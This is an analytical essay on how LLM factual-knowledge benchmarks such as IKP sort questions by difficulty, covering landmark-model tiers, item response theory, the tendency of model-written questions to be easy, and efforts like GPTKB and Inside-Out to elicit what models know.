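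The monotonicity filter adds another circularity. It removes every question on which a weaker landmark beat a stronger one, so the remaining questions make knowledge look more orderly than it is. Models know different things, and the order of the landmarks is less certain than the table suggests. Meta's Llama 3 70B has less than a third of the parameters of Qwen 3 235B, but it scored the same 72% on T4 and did better on T5, with 32% against 19%. The landmarks' parameter counts are only a rough guide to how large a model must be to answer the questions in a tier.

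### Single runs and lucky guesses

Li asked each landmark model each question once, at temperature 0, a setting at which a model is supposed to always choose the most probable next word. In practice, commercial services can still return different answers to the same question at this setting. Sturb and LawrenceC add that temperature 0 is an unusual choice for testing, and that many providers of reasoning models advise against it. Li acknowledges that he did not repeat the runs to measure the noise.

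Li's published scores allow a rough check of whether the tiers are stable. If they were, every landmark would score 100% on its own tier and 0% on higher ones. Qwen 2.5 0.5B scores 94% on T1 but 15% on T2, so it is marked correct on about 30 of the 200 questions that should be in T2 because it failed them. Qwen 2.5 7B scores 97% on T2 and 31% on T3. Marking errors are unlikely to explain much of this, since Li's manual check found that the judge was wrong only 0.1–0.2% of the time.

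Half marks can't explain it either. IKP gives half a mark for naming a computer scientist's field without supporting detail, but T2 has no questions about computer scientists, and in T3 half marks could add at most about nine points. The landmarks may have answered differently on different occasions, or Li may have used different servers or settings. Sorting the questions again would probably move a sizeable minority of them to different tiers.

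Lucky guesses affect scores most in the top tier, T7. A model that has never encountered Tadekho Hill may still guess Canada, a large country with many hills. IKP's July scoring doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, so guessing can't lower a score. SmolLM2-360M, an open model with only 362 million parameters, scores 18% on T7, more than its 13% on T3 and nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 20%. It can't plausibly recall the most obscure facts better than moderately obscure ones. Half marks probably explain much of this result, because half of the T7 questions ask about computer scientists, and a model can often earn half marks by guessing a common field such as security.

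This makes it hard to tell how quickly T7 is getting easier for newer models. Li originally meant it to hold questions that no existing model could answer, and in the April version every model scored close to zero. The median score is now about 8%, and the best models reach 22–28%. But Li attributes the earlier near-zero scores to the old scoring, in which penalties for wrong answers cancelled out the credit for correct ones, so the rise doesn't show that newer models have learned these facts.

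The number of wrong answers is more informative. GPT-5.5 earned 20% of the marks on T7 and got 72% of the questions wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also earned 20%, but got only 20% wrong and declined to answer many of the others. A model that guessed at everything would not get that result, so Claude Fable 5 probably knows some T7 facts.

Some T7 questions are too easy for that tier. More than a quarter of the 201 models correctly answer each of nine such questions, and 64% correctly answer one of the nine, about the computer scientist Ivan Beschastnikh. Li agrees that all nine are in the wrong tier. It is unlikely that all six landmarks were unable to answer a question that most other models answer correctly, so something probably went wrong when Li sorted the Beschastnikh question.

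Repeated attempts would reduce the effect of slips and lucky guesses. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) describes a set of 5,480 mathematics questions whose difficulty the researchers estimated with only three models, each of which tried every question 8 to 16 times. Repeated attempts distinguish a model that is right once in 12 attempts from one that is right every time. For factual questions, a tester could reword the question or raise the temperature so that the attempts are not nearly identical.

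### How well each tier separates models

For each tier, Li fitted a straight line relating the accuracy of the 93 open models to the logarithm of their size. The slope shows how many percentage points of accuracy a tenfold increase in parameters adds. The table lists these slopes with the scores of three models.

| Tier | Points gained per tenfold increase | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-5.5 |
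|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 7.2 | 87% | 99% | 100% |
| T2 | 14.4 | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| T3 | 27.5 | 13% | 86% | 99% |
| T4 | 29.7 | 5% | 72% | 96% |
| T5 | 22.4 | 0% | 32% | 95% |
| T6 | 7.7 | 0% | 8% | 67% |
| T7 | 2.2 | 0% | 3% | 20% |

Accuracy on a tier follows an S-shaped curve as models grow. It stays near zero while models are too small, climbs over a certain range of sizes, and levels off near 100%. A tier's slope is steep if the climb falls within the range of sizes tested. T1 is nearly flat because all but the smallest models already score near 100%, and T6 and T7 are nearly flat because most open models still score close to zero.

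Li gives every tier 200 questions and concedes that this is wasteful. If a model knows half of T4, its score on 200 questions will typically be off by about 3.5 points by chance, depending on which questions were chosen. T4 scores rise 29.7 points with each tenfold increase in model size, so an error of 3.5 points is equivalent to making the model about 1.3 times larger. A model that scores 8% on T7 will typically be off by only 1.9 points, but T7 scores rise just 2.2 points per tenfold increase, so that error is equivalent to making the model about 7 times larger. T7 would need more than 10,000 questions to estimate size as precisely as 200 questions from T4.

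Li therefore suggests giving more questions to T3, T4 and T5. For a quick test he recommends 200 questions drawn mainly from T3, which ranks models almost exactly as the full set does (a rank correlation of 0.965, against 0.742 for T2). This is sensible for comparing models of very different sizes, but it would work badly for the strongest models. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and xAI's Grok 3 all score 98% or 99% on T3, and their scores differ clearly only in higher tiers, such as T6, where they score 67%, 60% and 47%.

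### Item response theory

People who design school and university exams also need to know how hard each question is. The simplest measure is the share of test-takers who get it right. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024), in *Are You Doubtful?*, tried to predict this share for exam questions from how uncertain language models were about the answers. But the share depends on who took the exam, so every question looks harder if the students are weak.

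Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Its simplest form is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model after a 1960 work by Georg Rasch. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 95% if it is three units higher, and 5% if it is three units lower.

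The data are a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and each cell records whether the model answered correctly. Software then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table. A question that only able models answer correctly gets a high difficulty, and a model that answers such questions correctly gets a high ability, so each set of estimates depends on the other.

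The two-parameter version adds a discrimination value for each question, which allows some questions to be more informative than others, as *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) explains. On a question with high discrimination, the probability of a correct answer rises sharply around a certain ability. Li's S-shaped curves have much the same form, with the logarithm of a model's size in place of ability. There is some independent support for relating size to ability. AIMS's *Conclusion*, a chapter in a Stanford lab's textbook on measuring AI, cites 2025 work by Truong and colleagues in which estimated ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

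The landmark rule assumes that every model below a certain point fails a given question and every model above it succeeds. Under IRT, a model can sometimes miss an easy question and answer a harder one by chance, though *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* calls this surprising.

The formula also gives an estimate of how many good questions the monotonicity filter might discard. Suppose the six landmarks have abilities of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and a good question has a difficulty of 0. Their chances of answering it correctly are then about 0.7%, 5%, 27%, 73%, 95% and 99%. If their answers are otherwise independent, the landmark rule puts the question in T4, where it belongs, only 48% of the time. It puts the question in T3 or T5 35% of the time and in some other tier about 2% of the time. The filter discards it the remaining 15% of the time.

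I chose those abilities for convenience, so the match with Li's 15% is a coincidence.

 The example does show, though, that a filter of this kind could discard that many questions without any of them being faulty.

IRT has become a common tool for studying language models since 2025. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied the one-parameter IRT model to six existing tests, mostly of reasoning and school subjects. They took the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 models per test from a public leaderboard, estimated each question's difficulty, and sorted the questions into ten groups of equal size. They then tested Qwen3 models whose answers had not been used in the sorting, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. The estimated difficulties were only weakly related to human ratings such as school grade, so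 people's intuitions about difficulty would be a poor substitute for testing the questions on models.

Other researchers have used IRT to examine or shorten tests. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) analysed 41,871 questions from 11 tests and found weaknesses in how they measure ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes two further uses from 2025. Kipnis and colleagues cut six tests totalling 28,632 questions to less than 3% of that size, and Hofmann and colleagues' Fluid Benchmarking picks each question based on the model's results so far. On IKP, a method like Fluid Benchmarking could move a strong model quickly past T1 and T2 and spend most of its questions on T5 and T6.

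IRT could be applied to IKP using existing data, since AIMS's *IKP* page provides the answers of 170 models to all 1,400 questions. With that many models, one lucky guess would hardly affect a question's estimated difficulty, and no single model would define a tier. The Beschastnikh question would be rated fairly easy, whatever the six landmarks had answered. Discrimination values would also identify questions that strong models miss more often than weak ones, and a person could check these before deciding whether to drop them.

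The estimates would still be uncertain. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulties estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large samples of people. It proposes recording the probability a model gives to the correct option, instead of only whether the model was right, but this suits multiple-choice questions better than IKP's open ones. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues point out that standard IRT software was developed for human exams, whereas tests of AI usually have few models and very many questions. They add that the models' abilities may form clusters. Many of IKP's 170 models are closely related, so they provide less independent evidence than 170 unrelated models would.

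The choice of IRT model also affects the results. In the one-parameter version, two models that answer the same number of questions correctly on the same test get the same ability score. *Position* (2025) notes that in versions where questions differ in discrimination, two models with equal accuracy can get different scores, depending on which questions they missed. Both kinds usually assume that one number can describe everything a model knows. This seems too simple, since a model may be strong on Japanese history, such as the Meiji Constitution, and weak on English history, such as the Battle of Hastings.

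IRT also cannot measure the difficulty of a question that every model misses. The answers show only that the question is too hard for the strongest model, and they look the same whether the fact is extremely obscure or the answer key is wrong.

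## Why do questions that a model writes from memory come out easy?

The quickest way to produce questions for sorting into tiers is to ask a language model to write them. But its questions tend to be mostly easy, even when it is asked for hard ones.

### GPT-5's questions for IKP

For the first part of IKP, Li had OpenAI's GPT-5 write questions and answers from memory, in batches of 50. Each request gave example questions with answers and described the target tier by the size at which models should start to answer correctly, such as 32 to 235 billion parameters for T4. It also named one of eight regions, such as South Asia or Oceania, and one of six kinds of subject, such as people, publications or measurements. The region and kind of subject changed from batch to batch. The answers had to be short and easy to verify.

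About 82% of the candidates fell in T1 or T2, meaning Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could answer them. Li says this happened regardless of the difficulty requested. He concludes that a model can't reliably write factual questions beyond its knowledge horizon, the point past which it no longer reliably holds the facts.

A knowledge horizon doesn't explain the result very well, though. GPT-5 scores 44% on T6, so it knows many facts that are far more obscure than most it asked about. Something else must have kept its questions easy. Even its harder questions were not always about obscure facts. GPT-5 wrote the question about the date of the Battle of Hastings, for example, which ended up in T3.

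The 82% figure is also hard to interpret, because Li doesn't report how many candidates GPT-5 wrote or how many he requested for each tier. He used GPT-5 mainly to fill T1 and T2, with T3 and T4 as a supplement. If four out of five requests were for T1 or T2, 82% would be unremarkable. He says the requested difficulty made no difference, which implies that he compared the tiers he asked for with the tiers he got, but he doesn't give the breakdown.

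The final set contains 401 of GPT-5's questions, with 166 in T1, 152 in T2, 51 in T3 and 32 in T4. These numbers partly reflect how Li planned the set. He capped each tier at 200 questions and filled T5 to T7 entirely from databases, so the absence of GPT-5's questions there doesn't prove that it wrote none that hard. He also reports no results for any other question writer, so it's unclear whether a stronger or weaker model, given the same requests, would have produced a different mix.

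### Writing with and without articles

A more direct test is to let a model write from source material, then take the material away. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, did this with GPT-4 Turbo. (The first author is Xiang Lisa Li, not Bojie Li of IKP.)

AutoBencher builds tests automatically. GPT-4 Turbo proposes topics, and the system keeps those whose Wikipedia articles have more than 500,000 views. It then searches Wikipedia for relevant articles, and GPT-4 Turbo writes questions and answers based on them. Because GPT-4 Turbo has the articles, it can ask about details it has never memorised and still give answers that the articles support. The models being tested have to answer without the articles.

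Li and colleagues tested how much the articles mattered by having GPT-4 Turbo write economics questions without them. They also paid people to use Wikipedia to write questions on the topics AutoBencher had found. The table shows how accurately models answered the questions.

| Who wrote the economics questions | Best model | Median model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, from memory | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with articles | 68% | 55% |
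| People, with Wikipedia | 87% | not reported |

Two models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo itself, answered every question written from memory correctly. The experiment covered only one subject and one writer. The set of questions may also have been small, because the median score of 95.23% is almost exactly 20 out of 21. Still, a fall from 95% to 55% is too large to be chance, even with a few dozen questions.

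The added difficulty may not all have come from obscure facts. One of the questions written from articles asks for a by-product of Henry Ford's decision to raise his workers' wages, and the answer in the key is that it gave them the means to become customers. Reduced staff turnover is also a defensible answer, but a model that gave it would probably be marked wrong. Reviewers found errors in only about 3% of the economics answers, but they were checking whether the article supported the answer, not whether another answer was equally good. The questions people wrote were easier than GPT-4 Turbo's, perhaps because they were less ambiguous, although people may also have chosen less obscure details.

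Li and colleagues also compare their results with LM-Examiner, an earlier test from *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (Bai, Ying and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 wrote that test's 10,000 questions from memory, ten in each of 1,000 categories taken from Google Trends. Li and colleagues report that ChatGPT scored over 97% on LM-Examiner but only around 60% on AutoBencher. In their detailed results, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 60% in economics, 51% in history and 42% in science.

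The gap is large, but the two tests measure different things. Only 22% of LM-Examiner's questions test recall, for example by asking which international organisation publishes the World Economic Outlook report. The others ask for explanation or analysis. ChatGPT got full marks on 97.7% of the recall questions. Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, got full marks on 90%, so these questions were easy even for a fairly small model.

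GPT-4 also marked the answers, without an answer key, and the choice of marker can greatly affect the scores. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues had four models each write 100 questions and mark the other three models' answers. Claude gave full marks to 41% or 42% of each model's answers, while the other markers gave full marks to at least 92%. Claude's questions may have been harder, but Claude was more likely a stricter marker, since it gave three different models almost the same score.

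LM-Examiner's questions were also easy by design. In a pilot study, GPT-4 had misjudged 18 out of 100 answers to questions from Natural Questions. Bai and colleagues thought this was mainly because it didn't know enough about the subjects, so they told it to write questions about things it understood thoroughly. Experts checked GPT-4's own answers to 100 of these questions and found them all correct. Because of that instruction, though, we can't learn from LM-Examiner how hard GPT-4's questions would have been if Bai and colleagues had asked for obscure ones.

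### Why typical subjects come first

A model writes a question the same way it writes anything else, by repeatedly choosing a probable next word. When asked for a question about a bridge, it is more likely to name the Golden Gate Bridge than a bridge in a small Latvian town, because far more texts mention the Golden Gate.

With the imaginary text of 10,000 facts from earlier, a model that chose facts in proportion to their mentions would write more than half of its questions about the 100 most common ones.

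The temperature setting can make this better or worse. At temperature T, the software raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for the choice of fact.

| Temperature | Share of questions about the 100 most common facts | Share about the 9,000 rarest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 53% | 23.5% |
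| 2 | 9% | 69% |

A high temperature makes a model name unlikely bridges more often, but it applies to the answer as well as the question, so the model also gives unlikely opening years more often. Real models choose names a word or part of a word at a time, so the figures are only a rough illustration.

Asking for many different questions helps a little, because the model has to move on once it has used the famous bridges. Rotating regions and subjects, as in IKP, has a similar effect. But the South Asian publications a model is most likely to name are still well known, so the questions become more varied without necessarily becoming obscure. LM-Examiner's questions, for example, were spread more evenly across subjects than those in Natural Questions, yet ChatGPT got nearly all of them right. Bai and colleagues also found that when four models wrote questions in the same 20 categories, each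 model's questions tended to form their own cluster, so one model may cover only part of a subject, however many questions it writes.

### Asking for rarer terms

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to choose less common subjects. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4, using rules with blanks to fill in. For example, a person allergic to A can't eat B if B contains Z, which is a type of A. A model might fill in dairy for A, a particular curry for B and butter for Z.

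The researchers used 200 such rules. For each one, they asked each model for 200 completed statements, then for another 200 with an added instruction to use less frequent terms. They used an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, to calculate each statement's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability InstructGPT assigns to the text. If the instruction worked, the second set should have a clearly lower average log-likelihood than the first.

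| Method | Average drop in log-likelihood from "common" to "rare" |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to use rarer terms | −0.02 |
| ChatGPT, told to use rarer terms | −0.14 |
| Step-by-step search with ranking | 0.48 |

The researchers considered a drop of more than 0.3 substantial. The negative numbers mean that the supposedly rare statements were, if anything, slightly more probable than the ordinary ones. The researchers also tried ten wordings of the instruction on GPT-4. Some asked for less common words or entities, and one asked for terms with a lower probability in a language model's distribution. None reliably produced rarer statements.

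The method in the last row, called LINK, fills one blank at a time:

1. A language model lists up to 200 options for the blank.
2. A second model removes options that are false or of the wrong kind.
3. A third model calculates how probable each partly completed statement is, and the software keeps the least probable ones.
4. The process repeats for the next blank.

The options still come from a model's memory, in this case a model older than GPT-4. That model could evidently produce rarer terms when a separate program chose among its suggestions. Using GPT-4 to supply the options made little difference, but removing the ranking step made the "common" and "rare" statements indistinguishable.

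The comparison is somewhat generous to LINK because the method also produced common statements, by keeping the most probable options at each step. The gap of 0.48 therefore seems to reflect both common statements made more probable and rare ones made less probable. The researchers also tried ranking GPT-4's finished statements, which barely helped, but they discarded only the top or bottom quarter. A stricter selection from a much larger pool might have worked better.

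These results apply only partly to knowledge probes. The statements test inference, for example that an organisation with a branch in Chile's Tarapacá Region has an office in South America. "Rare" here means that a model finds the sentence improbable, not that few texts state the fact. One "rare" example says that a person with hepatitis should take sofosbuvir, a well-known drug for hepatitis C. The researchers also avoided rules that called for facts they thought models wouldn't know, such as the exact height of a tree, whereas IKP asks about precise facts of that kind.

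Rare statements were somewhat harder for models. GPT-4 judged 23.6% of the common statements correctly under all 13 wordings of the question, compared with 18.7% of the rare ones. So the study supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that telling these two models from 2023 to use rarer terms did not make their choices rarer. Newer models may follow such an instruction better. The questions that GPT-5, released in 2025, wrote for IKP suggest that the problem persisted, but we can't be sure without a breakdown by requested tier.

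### Requested and measured difficulty

When Li asked GPT-5 for a T4 question, he gave it a label and some examples. GPT-5 couldn't count the documents that state a fact or test its question on the landmark models, so it had to guess what a model with 32 billion parameters would miss and one with 235 billion would get right.

Models have some sense of which entities are popular, but it is much weaker among the rarest ones, as Mozafari and colleagues found with OLMo. A model can probably tell a famous museum from an obscure one, but it would struggle to identify which of two obscure museums belongs in T5 and which in T6.

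People can also misjudge which questions are hard. Bai and colleagues expected questions that call for analysis to be harder than questions that test recall, but ChatGPT got full marks on 99.8% of the analysis questions and 97.7% of the recall questions, and Vicuna-13B on 98.3% and 89.9%. A fluent, sensible answer is often enough for a question about the effects of divorce on children, but a question about a name or date requires the specific fact. Models that had not been trained on conversations did better on the recall questions, probably because they were bad at writing long answers. A writer that makes its questions more analytical in order to make them harder may therefore make them easier for today's chat models.

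Measurements of difficulty can help a writer. AutoBencher normally works in rounds. After each round, it gives GPT-4 Turbo a tested model's accuracy on each topic and prompts it for harder topics. Li and colleagues also ran a version without this feedback, in which they only told GPT-4 Turbo to propose difficult topics. The writer had access to articles in both versions. The table shows how many questions the best model got wrong.

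| Subject | Told to choose difficult topics | Given measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| History | 26% | 44% |
| Economics | 21% | 32% |
| Science | 14% | 48% |

Training on measured difficulty can also work. In *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*, Tomikawa and Uto (2025) had a range of question-answering systems attempt existing questions about reading passages, then used the Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty. They trained Llama 3.1 to write a question for a given passage and difficulty score. In a second stage, they trained it on pairs of questions to make the model more likely to write the one whose measured difficulty was closer to the requested score.

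The trained models wrote harder questions when asked to. For GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that received examples but no such training, the requested difficulty and the measured difficulty were not correlated. Li describes a similar result with GPT-5 on a different task.

*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) describes another way to control difficulty. The researchers repeatedly showed a language model samples of easy and hard questions and asked it to explain the difference. When they edited questions to fit or violate these explanations, the measured difficulty moved in the expected direction. The explanations also predicted the difficulty of new questions at least as well as models trained for that purpose.

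These studies are evidence that language models can control difficulty to some extent. In both, though, the models learned from questions whose difficulty had already been measured, and GPT-5 had no such help. Reading comprehension also differs from recall because the passage contains the information needed for the answer, so a writer can make a question harder by requiring an extra inference or choosing more tempting wrong options. A writer working from memory has to know a more obscure fact to make a knowledge probe more obscure. Training on measured difficulty might still help a model find the most obscure facts it knows, and GPT-5's score on T6 suggests that it knows many.

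### How checking answers removes hard questions

A model that writes questions from memory sometimes gets the answers wrong, so test-makers check them, often with another model. For IKP, Li had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 check GPT-5's answers and also checked about 10% by hand. Checks like these improve the answer key but can make a test easier.

Even a perfect check would remove more hard questions than easy ones, because models make more mistakes about rare facts. *In Search of the Long-Tail* reports a test of LINK on a few of the rules without the model that checks the options. People judged 60% of the common statements correct, down from 93% with the checking model, and 33% of the rare ones, down from 91%. A perfect checker would have had to discard 40% of the unchecked common statements and 67% of the rare ones.

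Real checkers also reject correct answers when they haven't learned the fact. The checking model in *In Search of the Long-Tail* often did this, so the researchers started with a required confidence of 85% and lowered it in steps of five points if no options passed.

Suppose a model writes 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and answers 98 of the easy ones and 60 of the hard ones correctly. A second model correctly answers 98% of the easy questions and half of the hard ones. The test-maker keeps a question only if both models answer it correctly. If the two models' mistakes are independent, about 96 easy questions and 30 hard ones will remain. The share of hard questions therefore falls from half of the candidates to 24% of the finished test.

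In practice, two models tend to know many of the same facts, so more than 30 hard questions would probably survive the check, though never more than 50. The check removes questions about facts that only one of the two models knows, and these are likely to be more obscure than facts that both know.

If the second model instead saw the proposed answer and only had to approve it, it might let through a wrong answer that sounded plausible. Most models would then be marked wrong on that question, including those that knew the fact, so the question would look very hard.

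Li doesn't say whether Claude Opus 4.6 saw GPT-5's answers before giving its own, or how many questions Claude rejected. It is also unclear whether he calculated the 82% before or after this check. If he calculated it before, the check can't have affected that figure, though it could still have removed some of the harder questions from the final 401.

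## Is a model's own knowledge a hard limit on the questions it can write?

Li thinks GPT-5's questions came out easy because of its knowledge horizon, which no change to the request could move. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A knowledge probe is valid only if its answer key is correct.
2. A model that writes from memory has to take the key from its own stored knowledge.
3. Beyond its horizon a model no longer reliably holds the facts, so many of the answers it supplies there will be wrong.
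4. A model writing from memory therefore can't reliably write valid probes about facts beyond its horizon.

He treats the clustering of GPT-5's candidates in T1 and T2 as confirmation that the limit is structural.

The argument is hard to fault. A model could guess a founding year correctly, but nobody could tell which of its guesses were right without checking another source. But the conclusion is narrower than it sounds, and it doesn't explain what GPT-5 did.

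### Asking, answering and judging difficulty

To write a good hard probe, a model has to ask a clear question about something real, supply the right answer, and know that the question is hard. A model can have some of these abilities and lack others.

Asking a question requires less knowledge than answering it. One of IKP's T6 questions is "In what year was Universitas Imelda Medan founded?" (answer: 2019). A model that has encountered the university's name can ask this without knowing the year, and a person can then look it up. Some questions don't require a name. US patents are numbered consecutively, so a model can ask who invented the device in patent 7,654,321 without having encountered the patent.

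Supplying the answer is harder than writing the question. Li and a few colleagues have long tested new models by asking about Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenge titles from 2023. GPT-4o could therefore have written a good question about the 2023 challenges, but it would have made up the answer.

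Dates are especially risky in an answer key, because any year in a sensible range looks plausible. Li found that models wrongly answered 37–47% of IKP's founding-year questions, compared with under 1% of its questions about capitals.

Judging a question's difficulty requires information about what other models can answer. If the model writing it can't answer it, that is an ambiguous clue. The model may fail because the fact is obscure, because the subject doesn't exist, or because several towns share the name in the question. Its memory alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the questions it can't answer will include both excellent and worthless ones.

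A model's own knowledge therefore limits the answers it can supply much more than the questions it can write. If someone else supplies the answers, a model can write questions well beyond what it knows.

### How far GPT-5's knowledge reaches

Li's results give a rough idea of GPT-5's horizon. The table shows its marks on each tier and the share of questions it got wrong. It declined to answer most of the others. The last column estimates how often GPT-5 was wrong when it did answer. These estimates are upper limits because of IKP's half marks.

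| Tier | Marks earned | Wrong answers | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| T4 | 92% | 6% | 6% |
| T5 | 80% | 5% | 6% |
| T6 | 44% | 26% | 37% |
| T7 | 17% | 31% | 65% |

Reliability drops most between T5 and T6, though these figures show no sharp cutoff. If GPT-5 had written T5 questions and discarded the ones it would have declined to answer, about 94% of its answer keys should have been right. Yet most of its candidates fell in T1 and T2, three or four tiers below T5, the last tier before the large drop.

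The preference for typical subjects explains this much better. Suppose a model knows all of the 1,000 most common facts in the imaginary text of 10,000 facts, but only one in five of the other 9,000. It then knows 1,800 rare facts, which is 64% of everything it knows, so if it chose evenly among the facts it knows, most of its questions would be about rare ones. With the same knowledge, only about 6% would be if it chose in proportion to how often the text mentions each fact.

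A defender of Li's reading could reply that answering a question is easier than thinking one up. In IKP, GPT-5 sees the name of an obscure museum and has to supply the year, whereas a question writer has to come up with the museum too. Some evidence suggests that this matters. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that follow the order in which a Wikipedia article introduces two things with questions that reverse it. When the questions covered facts GPT-5 had stored, it could answer 82.9% of those in the original order without reasoning, but only 74% of the reversed ones. With multiple-choice options, the reversed questions were no harder than the others. So a model can store a link between two names and still struggle to recall one from the other.

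If names are harder to recall than years, a model will be able to answer questions about more obscure subjects than it can think to write about. Part of Li's explanation could then still hold. But a gap of nine points is small next to a shortfall of three or four tiers, and a model that fails to think of a museum may still know when it opened. Li reports no test in which GPT-5 is given only the names of the subjects in T5 and T6 and writes both the questions and the answers. Such a test would help settle the matter. If GPT-5's answer keys were right about as often as its answers were in Li's test, the main obstacle would be choosing subjects.

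### Listing everything a model can state

One way to get past a model's favourite subjects is to keep asking until it has used them up. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, did this on a very large scale with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They called the result GPTKB, and built it in a loop:

1. A program gives the model a subject and asks for facts about it as triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. One example is "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT".
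2. The model picks out which of the objects are names of particular people, places, organisations or other things.
3. The program adds every new name to a queue and asks the model about each one in turn.

Hu and colleagues started their program from a single subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. It reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. They stopped it after ten layers and 27 hours. By then it had queried the model about 5.8 million names and received facts about 2.9 million of them, for a total of 101 million triples.

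This works for much the same reason as LINK, the step-by-step search described earlier. A program outside the model determines what comes next. Once the model has described the famous subjects, the queue supplies less famous ones. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with the stronger GPT-4.1.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 |
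| Subjects | 2.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million |
| Subjects found in Wikidata | 37% | 43% |
| Subjects confirmed by web search | 74% | 85% |
| Triples judged true | 31% | 75.5% |
| Triples judged plausible | 61% | 5% |
| Triples judged implausible or false | 8% | 19.5% |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 |

More than half of the subjects in each version were missing from Wikidata, so the method reaches beyond the usual reference lists. But some of the missing subjects don't exist. GPT-4o-mini made up series of fictional characters, such as Officer K.I.T.T. XV and Officer K.I.T.T. XVI.

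The accuracy figures come from samples of 1,000 triples, which a second model compared with short extracts from search results. The share of "plausible" triples fell from 61% to 5%, probably because the second evaluation used different boundaries between categories, so the figures don't show that GPT-4.1 is both more truthful and more often wrong than GPT-4o-mini. The 2024 paper has a fairer comparison, which tested models on similar numbers of subjects. Web searches confirmed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples, 69% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, and 78% of those from GPT-4o. For v1.5, a check of 100 triples by hand found 75% right and 14% wrong.

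In all of these results, the models were better at naming real things than at stating facts about them. In the same comparison, searches confirmed that 98% of GPT-4o's subjects exist and that 78% of its triples are true. We should expect this if asking a question takes less knowledge than answering it.

A test-maker could turn triples into questions. For example, the entry for the Merlion statue in Singapore gives its designer as Lim Nang Seng and its height as 8.6 metres. But of 200 triples drawn at random from v1.5, about 151 would be true, 39 would be false, and the checker couldn't settle the other 10. That error rate is far higher than SimpleQA's roughly 3%, and landmark testing would probably put most of the questions with wrong answer keys in T7.

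The list also doesn't show where the model's knowledge stops. In the first version, the share of subjects that web searches could confirm declined gradually, to about 70% in the tenth layer. Hu and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem. They expect the unreliable tail to start further out but to be just as hard to separate from the rest.

The list is also incomplete. As *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) points out, the 2024 run was a single run in English with an artificial depth limit, so it can't show how much longer the list would have grown. Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In one group of 52 runs, each produced about 21 triples, but together they produced 79 different ones. Some of the 79 are rewordings of each other, but a single pass evidently misses a lot.

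A fact that links two names can also turn up under only one of them. Of GPTKB's 318,000 triples that name someone's spouse, only 8,000 have a matching triple in the opposite direction. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) describes the larger goal of this work as an "epistemic twin", a written approximation of everything a model knows. Hu and colleagues more modestly describe the results of such methods as a lower bound on what the model knows.

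### Answers that a model never gives

A list of this kind can contain only what the model produces, but models hold some facts that they almost never produce. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for such facts in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions built from Wikidata. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or an author.

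For each question, the researchers collected 1,000 answers from the model at temperature 1. If the correct answer in the answer key wasn't among them, they added it by hand. They then ranked all the answers using a linear classifier, a simple program trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. But for 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

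One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It never produced the answer in the key, "Volvo Buses", though it sometimes answered "Volvo". The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second.

Some of the 9% may be luck. If a model produces 20 different wrong answers, a random ranking will put the right answer first about 5% of the time. The ranking also comes from a trained classifier, so these results don't mean the model could have stated the answer if asked in a better way. But for all three models and all four kinds of question, the classifier ranked answers better than any method based on the model's output probabilities, which luck would not explain.

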